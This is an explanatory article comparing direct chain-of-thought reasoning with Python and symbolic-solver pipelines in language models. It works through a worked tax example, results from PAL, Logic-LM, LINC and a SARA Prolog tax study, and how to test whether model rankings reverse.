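# Direct reasoning and code generation in language models: why rankings can change when a symbolic solver is added

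## Two ways a language model can answer a problem

A large language model is a computer program that produces text a small piece at a time, choosing each piece to fit what came before. Companies train these models on enormous collections of writing and computer code, and the trained models can answer questions. Some questions take several steps to answer, such as those about a tax bill, a timetable or a logic puzzle. In direct reasoning, the model works through the question in its own text, usually step by step, without outside software. A symbolic pipeline instead has the model write a formal program, which separate software (an interpreter or a solver) runs to return the answer.

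Language models are usually ranked by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. The ranking depends partly on whether the testers had the models reason directly or write code for a solver, because the model that is best at carrying out a long calculation may not be the best at writing a correct program for it. A ranking from direct reasoning may therefore be the wrong one to use when choosing a model to connect to a solver.

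### One tax sum, worked twice

Suppose a town lets each resident subtract $3,000 per child from their income, then taxes the first $20,000 of what remains at 10% and the rest at 25%. Dana earned $41,500 and has two children. How much tax does she owe?

A model that reasons directly might write this:

> Two children give a deduction of 6,000, which leaves 35,500. Ten percent of the first 20,000 is 2,000. Twenty-five percent of the other 15,500 is 3,875. Dana owes 5,875.

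This running text is called a chain of thought. The model predicts every number in it the same way it predicts the words, without using a calculator. It can misread the rule and apply 25% to the whole 35,500, which gives 8,875, or it can leave out the children. It can also get the rule and the facts right but write 3,785 instead of 3,875.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) read 50 incorrect chains of thought that Google's LaMDA model had produced on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. In 46% of them, the working was nearly right, with only an arithmetic slip, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. The other 54% had serious errors of meaning or were incoherent.

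On the second route the model writes a few lines of Python, a general programming language:

```
income = 41500
children = 2
taxable = income - 3000 * children
low = min(taxable, 20000)
high = max(taxable - 20000, 0)
tax = 0.10 * low + 0.25 * high
```

A Python interpreter runs the lines and returns 5,875. Turning the words into the program is translation, and carrying out its steps is execution. Using the interpreter prevents the multiplication slip, but the model can still misread the problem. If it applies 25% to all the taxable income, it will write `tax = 0.25 * taxable`, and the interpreter will return 8,875 without warning. Writing a program also adds another kind of failure, because a misspelled variable name can stop the run before it produces an answer.

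Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, classified 198 failures of such programs on questions about financial reports. In 47% the program held a wrong value, typically a figure taken from the wrong place in the report. In 33% the logic was wrong, in 15% both were, and the remaining 5% turned out to be right answers. The list includes no arithmetic errors because Python did the arithmetic. They explain that this matters for long calculations because a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has only about a half-percent chance (0.9<sup>50</sup>) of getting fifty in a row right. A Python loop can do the additions in a couple of lines, however many there are.

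### Plans, descriptions and solvers

The Python program for Dana's tax is a plan that sets out what to compute and in what order. The plan is easy to find because the question, like the tax rule, goes from income to tax. It is harder to find when the question says that Dana has two children and owes $5,875, and asks what she earned. Before it can write the steps in Python, the model has to notice that she must be in the upper band, then work out that it should subtract 2,000, divide by 0.25, and add back 20,000 and 6,000. If the model gets this plan wrong, the interpreter will execute it without correcting it.

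A declarative language removes this part of the work. The program states what is true of the problem, and a solver finds the values that fit. For Z3, a solver from Microsoft, the model could write the following, in slightly simplified notation:

```
children == 2
taxable == income - 3000 * children
tax == If(taxable <= 20000, 0.10 * taxable,
          2000 + 0.25 * (taxable - 20000))
tax == 5875
solve(income)
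```

Z3 returns 41,500. The rule is written the same way whether the unknown is the tax or the income. Prolog, an older language with a long history in legal software, is also declarative. A Prolog program consists of facts, such as `children(dana, 2)`, and rules, such as `owes_tax(P) :- taxable(P, T), T > 0`, which means that a person owes tax if their taxable amount is above zero. The user enters a query, and the Prolog engine works backward from it through the rules until it reaches facts that answer it.

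The choice of language matters more for some problems than for others. In *SatLM*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's Codex answer the same problems using chain of thought, Python programs and Z3 descriptions. On all of GSM8K, Python scored 72.7%, Z3 71.8% and chain of thought 62.7%. On a harder subset, where the human solutions use systems of equations, Z3 scored 69.4%, chain of thought 46.5% and Python 43.4%. Writing a Python program and writing a Z3 description are therefore different tasks, and a result for one does not carry over to the other.

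A solver can also detect some faults that an interpreter cannot. Ye and colleagues list three outcomes in which Z3 gives no answer. The first is an error, such as a syntax mistake or a run that takes too long, which would also stop a Python program. The second is a contradiction. If the model copies Dana's tax twice, once as 5,875 and once as 5,785, no income fits. The third is ambiguity. If the model leaves out the line about the two children, many incomes fit, one for each possible number of children. None of these checks catches a misread rule if the misreading is consistent and leads to a single answer, because the solver's guarantee covers only the description it received, which may not match the problem.

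When a model gives no answer, researchers have to decide how to count the abstention. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) had models write Prolog for 100 US tax cases and recorded an abstention whenever the program failed to return a usable result within ten seconds. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 76 cases right by direct reasoning. With Prolog, it got 53 right and 13 wrong, and abstained on 34. The solver lowered its accuracy over all 100 cases, but it was right on 80% of the 66 cases it answered, slightly above its 76% by direct reasoning. Which figure matters more depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

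*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) instead used the model's chain-of-thought answer when a program did not run. On logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, only 32.6% of the programs written by OpenAI's GPT-4 ran. About two thirds of the answers behind the "solver" score on that benchmark therefore came from direct reasoning, which is easy to miss in a table.

### A score belongs to a model and its setting

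These comparisons often use two kinds of model. A chat model is trained to follow instructions and answer in conversation, and it writes a chain of thought mainly when prompted to. A reasoning model has had further training to write long chains of thought before it answers. Both kinds can be built on the same base model. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek did this with its chat model DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, so comparing them helps show what the extra training changes. Jurayj and colleagues treat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 as a similar pair, though they had to infer that the two are related from their launch dates and identical prices.

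The prompt also matters. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the problem. A few-shot prompt adds a handful of solved examples, which the model imitates without any change to its weights. For Dana's sum, the examples might be other families' tax bills, each with its Python program. They show the method and small conventions, such as which variable should hold the answer. In *Chain of Code*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model, on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 hard tasks. Using chain of thought both times, the model scored 56% when simply asked to think step by step and 73% when given three worked examples and told to follow their pattern.

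The elicitation setting is everything around the model that affects its score: the prompt, examples, tools, retries, token budget (how much text the model may write) and scoring rule. *PAL* (short for program-aided language models; Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a score can change while the model stays the same. The model was again Codex, and the benchmark was GSM8K.

| How Codex answered | Problems solved (%) |
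|---|---|
| Answer only, no working | 19.7 |
| Chain of thought | 65.6 |
| Python program, which the model also had to "run" in its own text | 23.2 |
| Python program, run by an interpreter | 72.0 |
| Chain of thought, majority vote over 40 attempts | 78.0 |
| Python program and interpreter, majority vote over 40 attempts | 80.4 |

The 23.2% row is the most informative. Its prompts were much like those that gave 72.0%, and only the interpreter was missing, so the code format alone cannot explain the gain. The last two rows show that how much a solver helps Codex depends on the number of attempts. The program route leads by 6.4 points with a single attempt, but by only 2.4 points with forty attempts and a vote.

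Seemingly cosmetic details of the prompt also affect the score. When Chen and colleagues replaced the meaningful variable names in their example programs with a, b and c, the score on GSM8K dropped from 71.6% to 60.2%. The names make no difference to how Python runs a program, but they evidently help the model keep track of which quantity is which. The statement "Codex scores 72% on GSM8K" is therefore incomplete, because Codex got that score with a particular prompt, an interpreter and one attempt per problem.

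### From chain of thought to Logic-LM

Early few-shot prompts paired each example question with only its answer. In January 2022, Wei and colleagues added the reasoning steps between the two. Eight such examples raised the score of Google's largest PaLM model on GSM8K from about 18% to 57%. The method helped only very large models, of around 100 billion parameters; smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. Wei and colleagues also tried prompting for just an equation before the answer, but this helped little on GSM8K. They concluded that the problems were too hard to turn into an equation in one step, which is an early sign that translating a problem into symbols is difficult in itself.

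In November 2022, two groups moved the calculation out of the model. Gao and colleagues had the model write Python with comments and descriptive names, then ran the code. To test whether arithmetic was the weak point, they replaced a number in each GSM8K problem with a random one of up to seven digits. Accuracy with chain of thought fell to 23.1%, while programs still solved 61.2% of the problems. In 16 of the 25 cases they checked by hand, the model's reasoning was worded almost identically for the small and large numbers, so the errors were in the arithmetic. But text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model with weak coding skills, did better with chain of thought than with programs. Its two successors did better with programs.

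Chen and colleagues published Program of Thoughts in the same month. It uses the same idea, but adds financial questions and gives the model a Python library for algebra. They report an average gain of around 12% over chain of thought. In the zero-shot version, the model sometimes wrote its reasoning in the program's comments, which Python ignores, and left out the code. To counter this, they made the comment symbol slightly less likely to appear.

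In May 2023, Pan and colleagues introduced Logic-LM, in which the model writes a description of the problem and sends it to one of four solvers, depending on the type of puzzle. On puzzles about the order of objects, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 75.3% with chain of thought to 87.6% with Logic-LM. On PrOntoQA, a set of artificial chains of deduction, it fell from 98.8% to 83.2%. Every program the model wrote for PrOntoQA ran, so the losses came from programs that gave the wrong answer. Elsewhere, Pan and colleagues found that GPT-4 had confused "below" with "above" and given the solver a reversed constraint.

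All these methods need a problem that can be written as formal code. Suppose Dana's town allows the deduction only for children who live at home, and her son is away at university but returns each summer. A program could call a function `lives_at_home(son)`, but that function is hard to write in Python. Chain of Code, which Li and colleagues first released in December 2023, hands such lines back to the model. The interpreter runs the program line by line and records the value of every variable. When a line fails, the model receives the question, the earlier lines and the recorded values, and supplies the new values. The interpreter then continues running the program.

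On BIG-Bench Hard, with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, Chain of Code scored 84%, against 72% for chain of thought and 48% for Python alone. Its advantage over chain of thought came from the algorithmic tasks, where it scored 95% against 71%. On the language tasks, both scored 74%, and Python alone scored 18%. With a version of Google's PaLM 2, Chain of Code led chain of thought by 17 points when the prompt's examples came from the same task, but both scored 47% when the examples came from other tasks.

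These gains predate reasoning models. The chains of thought that scored lower than programs in 2022 and 2023 came from models such as Codex, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were prompted to write them. Models have since been trained to use tools as well as to reason. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) places Program-aided Language Models, Program of Thoughts, Logic-LM and Chain of Code in a first period, when researchers changed the prompt but not the model. Developers then began to train models on examples of tool use, and from about 2024 to reward them for using tools well, including for judging when a tool is worth calling. A gain of six points for Codex in 2022 is therefore poor evidence of what an interpreter adds to a model trained to reason or to use tools.

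## What counts as a reversal of rankings

Suppose the tax office in Dana's town is choosing between two language models, A and B. It tests both on the same problems, first by direct reasoning and then with a solver, and gets four scores. Adding the solver can change how the models compare in several ways, not all of which are a reason to choose a different model. These changes are easy to confuse, especially when a paper reports only two or three of the four scores.

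### Four patterns

A ranking reverses when A beats B in one setting but loses to B in the other. The scores in this table and the next three are invented percentages of problems solved.

| | Direct reasoning | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 |
| Model B | 70 | 75 |

The office should choose A if it wants direct reasoning and B if it plans to connect a solver. The clearest real example is the tax experiment by Jurayj and colleagues, where the best model changed with the setting.

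One-sided overtaking means that a weaker model with a solver beats a stronger model without one.

| | Direct reasoning | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 90 |
| Model B | 50 | 78 |

A leads in both columns, so the ranking is the same in both settings, even though B scores higher with a solver (78) than A does without one (70). Comparing those two scores mixes the difference between the models with the effect of the solver. The comparison is still useful if B is much cheaper, or if the office cannot connect A to a solver. If a paper leaves out A's score with the solver, readers cannot tell whether the order changed.

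Compression means that a setting brings the models to similar scores, so that their order is mostly chance.

| | Direct reasoning | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 94 |
| Model B | 60 | 95 |

B scores one point higher than A with the solver, but A could easily come out ahead again on a new set of problems, so the office might as well take the cheaper model.

An interaction means that the gap between the models differs from one setting to the other, whether or not their order flips.

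| | Direct reasoning | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 95 |
| Model B | 70 | 75 |

A's lead grows from 10 points to 20. If 1 stands for direct reasoning and 2 for the solver, the size of the interaction is:

```
interaction = (A2 − B2) − (A1 − B1)
```

Here the interaction is 20 − 10, or +10. Rearranging the terms gives (A2 − A1) − (B2 − B1), the solver's effect on A minus its effect on B, which is 15 − 5. The interaction is −25 in the reversal table, −8 in the overtaking table and −21 in the compression table. All four tables contain an interaction, so an interaction alone does not show that the ranking changed. A ceiling on scores can be enough to cause an interaction, because a model that already solves 95% of the problems can gain at most 5 points.

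### Telling a reversal from chance

A benchmark contains only some of the problems that its makers could have asked, and a different selection would give slightly different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary from one sample to another. If model A solves a share p<sub>A</sub> of n problems, and model B solves a share p<sub>B</sub> of another n, the standard error of the gap between them is:

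```
SE = √( pA(1 − pA)/n + pB(1 − pB)/n )
```

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a z-score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that chance alone produces a z-score beyond 1 in either direction about 32% of the time, and one beyond 1.96, the usual cutoff, about 5% of the time.

Suppose the scores in the reversal table came from 100 problems. A's 10-point lead in direct reasoning has a standard error of 6.1 points and a z-score of 1.6, so it is not significant. B's 15-point lead with the solver is significant, with a z-score of 2.3, and so is the 25-point interaction, with a z-score of 2.8. The office would have good evidence that the solver affects the two models differently, but not that A is better without it. In a reversal, the interaction is the sum of the two leads, so one large lead can make it significant even when the other is noise. Showing a reversal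 therefore requires each lead to be significant separately. With 400 problems, the standard errors would halve, and the same leads would both be significant.

Published scores can have the same problem. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models can be Logical Solvers*, list results for GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, with chain of thought and with Logic-LM. These are the percentages on the 500 problems of PrOntoQA, the set of artificial deductions on which Logic-LM made GPT-4 worse:

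| | Chain of thought | Logic-LM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.8 | 83.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 83.0 | 85.0 |

This is compression, although it looks like a reversal. Adding the solver eliminated GPT-4's lead, which was about nine standard errors with chain of thought, and the interaction (the change in the gap between the models) is about six standard errors. But the older model's lead with Logic-LM is only 1.8 points, with a standard error of 2.3, so the data are not enough to tell which model is better at writing these programs.

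The formula above assumes that each model answered its own random set of problems. Usually both models answer the same ones, and a paired test can use that. The common choice for right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's test, which ignores the problems that both models solved or both missed, because those do not favor either model. If b is the number of problems that only A solved and c the number that only B solved, then:

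```
z = (b − c) / √(b + c)
```

Suppose again that A solves 80 of 100 shared problems and B solves 70. If A alone solved 24 and B alone solved 14, the z-score is 1.6, as before. If A alone solved 12 and B alone solved 2, the totals are the same, but the evidence that A is better is much stronger. With only 14 problems separating them, it is safer to calculate the odds exactly. A fair coin would split 14 tosses at least this unevenly only 1.3% of the time.

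Miller recommends pairing wherever possible, since even unrelated models tend to do poorly on the same questions. If a paper reports only totals, readers have to use the formula for independent samples, which usually overstates the uncertainty. Treating related questions as independent understates it, because several questions about one passage carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. When Miller allowed for this on DROP, a reading test, the standard error tripled.

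Testing many models and reporting the most striking pair is another risk. Four models make six pairs. If all four are equally good and the six tests are independent, the chance that at least one pair passes the 5% cutoff is about 26%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) found a 19% chance in a simulation where the models answered the same questions. The paper also compares six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correcting for the number of comparisons, and three did afterward. Requiring two significant leads in opposite directions gives some protection against false reversals, but anyone who finds a reversal by searching through many models and prompts should still correct for the search or repeat the test on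 new problems.

### CodeLlama with a solver against GPT-4o without one

In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) tested OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o and a much smaller model, CodeLlama-13B, in a version specialized for Python. One of their benchmarks was ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 puzzles about a row of houses. Each house has a different owner, drink, pet and so on, and the clues are statements such as "Arnold is somewhere to the right of Eric". The models wrote Prolog, or Python with a library that searches for values satisfying a list of constraints. These are the average scores, using Python for the solver column:

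| | Direct reasoning | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.2 | 71.7 |
| CodeLlama-13B | not reported | 35.2 |

He and Wang write that CodeLlama can outperform GPT-4o on difficult puzzles, but this is true only when GPT-4o has no solver. CodeLlama's 7-point lead is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT-4o is 36.5 points ahead when it has the same kind of solver, so the overtaking is one-sided. It also depends on the size of the puzzles. GPT-4o scored 77.9% with direct reasoning on the easy puzzles, against 74.3% for CodeLlama with Python, but only 8.9% against 20.0% on the hard ones.

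All four scores were reported only for GSM8K, the grade-school math benchmark. GPT-4o fell from 94.6% with direct reasoning to 87.7% with Python, while CodeLlama rose from 22.1% to 38.9%. The interaction, which is GPT-4o's change minus CodeLlama's, is −23.7 points, but the ranking does not reverse because GPT-4o stays far ahead in both settings. The comparison is also slightly uneven because only CodeLlama's Python prompt included a solved example.

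He and Wang conclude that solvers help when a problem needs a large search and states nearly everything needed to solve it. House puzzles fit both conditions. The number of possible arrangements grows from four, for two houses with two features each, to 331,776, for four houses with four features each. A solver can try a value, find a contradiction, go back and try another. When GPT-4o reasoned in text, it mostly tried to deduce the answer step by step, and it sometimes ruled out arrangements that the clues allowed.

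On 300 EntailmentBank questions, which require combining everyday science facts, GPT-4o scored 81.8% by direct reasoning and only 27.4% with Prolog. For one question, it was given 25 sentences about space and measurement and had to choose the measurement best expressed in light-years. GPT-4o answered "the distance between stars" when reasoning directly. In Prolog, it copied the sentences as facts, but none of them gave the rule it needed for deciding which measurements suit light-years. It made up a rule that selects measures of how far an object moves.

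The 54-point loss probably exaggerates how badly solvers suit such questions, because GPT-4o wrote these programs without an example to follow. On ZebraLogic, adding a single example raised GPT-4o's score from 28.9% to 58.8% with Prolog, and from 38.1% to 71.7% with Python. The example showed a puzzle translated sentence by sentence, with each sentence copied as a comment above the code that expressed it. But on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, adding an example lowered GPT-4o's score with Python from 75.7% to 72.6%.

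Gains of this size can create a false reversal when models are tested under different conditions. GPT-4o scores 28.9% with Prolog and no example, while CodeLlama scores 35.2% with Python and an example. Grouping both results under "with a solver" would make CodeLlama look better at using one. A fair comparison requires the same language, examples and number of tries for both models.

The number of tries matters because He and Wang showed the model the error message after a syntax error and let it try again, for up to ten tries in total. The table gives GPT-4o's scores on GSM-Hard with Prolog.

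| Maximum tries | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 73 |
| 2 | 63 | 77 |
| 10 | 71 | 78 |

GPT-4o scored 69.1% on GSM-Hard by direct reasoning. Without an example, Prolog therefore scores 20 points lower than direct reasoning if the model gets one try, and slightly higher if it gets ten. Retries also widened CodeLlama's lead over GPT-4o on the house puzzles. On 160 medium-sized puzzles, CodeLlama using Python scored 32% with one try and 41% with ten, while GPT-4o solved about 24% by direct reasoning.

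### LINC and the small model that beat GPT-4

*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier case of one model overtaking another. Language models translated problems into first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "every dog barks", and the theorem prover Prover9 determined whether a conclusion was true, false or uncertain. The study compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with StarCoder+, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters trained mostly on code.

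On 360 problems from ProofWriter, a set of computer-generated deductions, StarCoder+ with the prover scored 10 points higher than GPT-4 with chain of thought. But GPT-4 with the prover reached 98.3%, about 16 points above StarCoder+ with the prover. GPT-4 also ranked higher when neither model had the prover, because StarCoder+ then did little better than guessing, so the order of the two models stayed the same.

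The test put direct reasoning at a disadvantage. The examples in the prompt came from another benchmark, FOLIO, whose problems have about five premises on average, compared with nearly 19 in ProofWriter. A model using chain of thought therefore had to reason over many more premises than its examples had shown. With the prover, it only had to translate the premises one at a time. StarCoder+ probably also benefited from a majority vote over ten attempts, because 38% of its translations contained syntax errors, compared with 13% of GPT-4's. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, found that four newer models solved at least 96% of ProofWriter problems with or without a solver.

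FOLIO's problems are in more natural English, and there the prover did not lift StarCoder+ above GPT-4 in either setting:

| | Chain of thought | With Prover9 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | 72.5 |
| StarCoder+ | 41.8 | 56.0 |

The gap halved, from 33.5 points to 16.5, which is an interaction without overtaking or reversal. GPT-4 scored slightly lower with the prover than with chain of thought, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 182 problems, it solved 29 only with chain of thought and 24 only with the prover. Olausson and colleagues compared these counts using McNemar's test, which can compare two methods on one model as well as two models. If the methods were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would occur 58% of the time.

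The two methods had similar totals but made quite different mistakes. With chain of thought, GPT-4 sometimes drew conclusions that did not follow. With the prover, it more often lost information when translating the problem into logic. In one problem, anyone who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry has read *Walden*. GPT-4 did not state in the logic that Harry is a person, so the prover could not prove that he gained knowledge and returned "uncertain". When the prover did return "true" or "false", it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain of thought. Both methods failed on only 21 problems, and Olausson and colleagues judged 16 of those to be ambiguous or wrongly specified.

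## A tax experiment in which three settings had three winners

Jurayj and colleagues ran nine models on the same US tax cases in three settings, so their study has no missing scores like CodeLlama's. The study was released in August 2025 and published in 2026 at AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference. GPT-5 solved the most cases by direct reasoning. When the models had to translate both the law and the case into Prolog, o3 solved the most. When the models were given the law already in Prolog, with solved examples to copy, GPT-4.1 solved the most.

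### The 100 tax cases

The cases come from the SARA (Statutory Reasoning Assessment) dataset, which Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme introduced in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020). They started from nine sections of the US tax code, covering topics such as tax rates, marriage, dependents and deductions. They cut very specific provisions, such as those on the employment of sailors, and made sure the remaining sections referred only to each other. A model can therefore work from the supplied text alone, although the answers differ from what a real taxpayer would owe.

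SARA has 376 short cases about invented people. In 276 of them, the question is whether a certain rule applies, and a model can get that right half the time by guessing. In the other 100, the question is how much tax someone owes. Jurayj and colleagues used only these 100. A model that always answered $0 would get five of them right.

In *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2025) work through a tax case about Alice, whose husband died in January 2017 and who keeps a home for their son. In 2019 she has an income of $236,422 and takes the standard deduction. Because her husband died in one of the two previous years, she counts as a surviving spouse and pays tax at the rates for a married couple. Subtracting the $24,000 deduction leaves $212,422, on which the tax is about $62,000. A model that fails to apply the surviving-spouse rule will use the wrong tax brackets, even if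 its arithmetic is correct.

Holzenberger and colleagues also translated all the statutes and cases into Prolog by hand. They wrote one rule for each subsection of the law and described the cases with a fixed vocabulary of 61 predicates, the names that Prolog facts begin with. In their style, a marriage between Dana and a man called Lee would look like this:

```
marriage_(dana_and_lee).
agent_(dana_and_lee, dana).
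agent_(dana_and_lee, lee).
start_(dana_and_lee, "2014-06-21").
```

The marriage is a named event, and the other facts refer to it by that name. A model could just as sensibly write `married(dana, lee)`, but the hand-written rules would not recognize it. When everything is in the right form, the Prolog engine answers every case correctly, so Prolog itself does not prevent a perfect score.

The original scoring rule accepted any answer within 10% of the true tax or within $5,000, whichever was larger. Under that rule, $8,875 would have counted as correct for Dana, who owes $5,875. Jurayj and colleagues accepted only answers that were right to the nearest dollar. They used the dataset's second release because its programs follow the wording of the cases most closely. *Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges* (Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2021) describes that release.

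### Three settings and nine models

For direct reasoning, the model received all nine sections of the law in plain English, the facts of the case and the question, and had to calculate the tax itself.

For zero-shot translation, the model received the same text but had to write a Prolog program containing the facts and whichever rules it needed. SWI-Prolog, a free Prolog engine, then ran the program. If the program did not return a result in the proper format within ten seconds, the case counted as an abstention. The model had one attempt and did not see any error message.

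For few-shot translation, the model and the solver both had the hand-made Prolog version of the law, so the model only had to write the facts of the case. It also received five other tax cases with their hand-made translations. To choose them, OpenAI's o4-mini ranked the other 99 cases by how closely their logical structure resembled that of the case being translated.

Zero-shot and few-shot translation therefore differ in more than the number of examples. *DeonticBench* (2026), a later benchmark that includes the same cases, reports that the law is about 6,100 tokens (small pieces of text) long and an average case is 83. In zero-shot translation, the model has to find the relevant rules in the long text and design its own way of expressing them, while in few-shot translation it has to express a few sentences in a vocabulary it is given. The tax cases also resemble one another, because Holzenberger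 and colleagues made them by combining random pairs of the yes-or-no cases and fixing the contradictions, so a model can do well by copying its examples carefully.

Eight of the nine models form four pairs, each with a chat model and a reasoning model. The pairs are GPT-4.1 and o3, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and two smaller chat models (Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, with 32 billion), each with a reasoning counterpart that DeepSeek had trained. Jurayj and colleagues tested GPT-5 separately, because it appeared to be a system of several models and had no obvious chat counterpart. These are the numbers of correct answers, out of 100, for the five largest models:

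| | Direct reasoning | Zero-shot translation | Few-shot translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 | 53 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 | 38 | 40 |
| o3 | 56 | 75 | 81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 | 39 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 | 11 | 78 |

None of the four smaller models solved more than two cases with zero-shot translation. Their scores in that setting are bunched so close to zero that their order means little.

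### Which leads are larger than chance

Of the three winners, only o3 was clearly ahead of the runner-up. It beat GPT-5 by 22 cases in zero-shot translation, with a z-score of 3.3. GPT-5 beat R1 by two cases in direct reasoning, and GPT-4.1 beat GPT-5 by one in few-shot translation, so a different set of cases could easily have reversed either result.

The evidence for reversals is stronger when the models are compared in pairs, using the formula for independent samples. GPT-5 beat o3 by 20 cases in direct reasoning (z = 3.1) but lost to it by 22 in zero-shot translation. R1 beat V3 by 52 cases in direct reasoning (z = 8.6) but lost to it by 38 in few-shot translation (z = 5.9).

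Comparing each of the ten pairs of models in three settings gives 30 comparisons, and a strict correction for that many would raise the z-score cutoff from 1.96 to about 3.1. The reversal between R1 and V3 easily meets the higher cutoff, but GPT-5's lead over o3 in direct reasoning falls just short. A paired test would probably give that lead a higher z-score, because all the models answered the same cases.

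o3 led GPT-4.1 by 8 cases in direct reasoning, and GPT-4.1 led o3 by 6 in few-shot translation, but these differences are too weak to count as a reversal, with z-scores of about 1.1 and 1.2. The gap between the models did change clearly across the two translation settings, from 36 cases in o3's favor to 6 in GPT-4.1's.

GPT-4.1's few-shot score also depended on o4-mini's choice of examples. In *Enabling Equitable Access to Trustworthy Financial Reasoning*, an extended version of the study, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) gave GPT-4.1 five random examples instead. Its correct answers dropped from 87 to 71, a larger change than any difference between GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and o3 in the few-shot setting.

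The direct scores are sensitive too. Sadowski and Chudziak gave GPT-4.1 the statutes and 96 of the tax cases and asked for the tax owed. It got 24% right, half of what Jurayj and colleagues found, although they accepted any answer within 10% of the true tax. The ten chat and reasoning models for which they report direct scores averaged only 1.5 seconds per question, so the chat models probably wrote out very little of their working. A different prompt can therefore change GPT-4.1's direct score by three times the gap between it and o3's.

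Jurayj and colleagues conclude that chat models "consistently outperform" reasoning models in few-shot translation. The four pairs give only partial support:

| Chat model and reasoning model | Direct reasoning | Few-shot translation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 22 and 74 | 78 and 40 |
| Llama 3.3 and its R1 version | 9 and 43 | 70 and 29 |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 48 and 56 | 87 and 81 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder and its R1 version | 13 and 38 | 42 and 47 |

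The ranking reverses by wide margins in the DeepSeek and Llama pairs, with the chat model ahead. The chat model also leads in the OpenAI pair, but not significantly. In the Qwen pair, the reasoning model leads, also not significantly, even though the chat model is a version specialized for code. A chart in the paper combines the DeepSeek and OpenAI pairs, giving the chat models 165 correct answers out of 200 and the reasoning models 121. The DeepSeek pair accounts for 38 of the 44-answer difference. GPT-5, which also reasons before it answers, was one case short of first place.

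### Programs that did not run

A count of correct answers does not show whether the other cases were abstentions or wrong answers. In this table, the second column gives the number of cases in which zero-shot translation produced an answer, and the last column gives the share of those answers that were correct.

| | Cases answered | Correct | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 90 | 75 | 83% |
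| GPT-4.1 | 70 | 39 | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 66 | 53 | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54 | 11 | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48 | 38 | 79% |

The three reasoning models were about equally accurate when their programs ran. The difference of three percentage points between o3 and GPT-5 could easily be due to chance. The models differed in how often their programs ran. If GPT-5 had answered 90 cases and stayed 80% accurate, it would have solved 72, only three fewer than o3.

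Failed programs also explain most of the reversal between R1 and V3. In few-shot translation, R1 answered 56 cases and got 71% of them right, while V3 answered 96 and got 81% right. If R1 had answered 96 cases with the same 71% accuracy, it would have solved about 69, and V3's lead would have been 9 cases instead of 38.

These estimates assume that the missing programs would have been as accurate as the ones that ran. That is probably optimistic, because the models may have failed more often on hard cases, but the estimates still weaken the idea that strong reasoners have a deep difficulty turning a legal case into logic. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that training to reason may make a model translate less carefully. But a program can also fail because of a missing bracket, an answer in the wrong format or a search that takes eleven seconds, and none of these means that the model misunderstood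 the law. The reversal still matters in practice, because a tax office that runs each program once gets no answer when the program fails, but the cause may be easy to fix.

The Llama pair is an exception. In few-shot translation, the reasoning version answered 86 cases and got 34% of them right, while the chat version answered 97 and got 72% of them right. Most of the reasoning model's programs ran but returned the wrong tax. Making more of them run would hardly have narrowed the gap, so in this pair the chat model was better at writing down the facts.

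Another part of the experiment suggests how much a second attempt would help. Jurayj and colleagues had each large model write two programs for every case and accepted an answer only if both programs returned it. In zero-shot translation, GPT-5 got 31 cases right under this rule. If each of its programs had a 53% chance of being right on every case, both would be right 28% of the time (0.53<sup>2</sup>). These figures are close, so GPT-5's failures seem to have depended little on the case. R1 got 17 cases right, compared with an expected 14. GPT-4.1 got 26 right, compared with an expected 15. Its failures were more persistent, which suggests that some cases were too hard for it.

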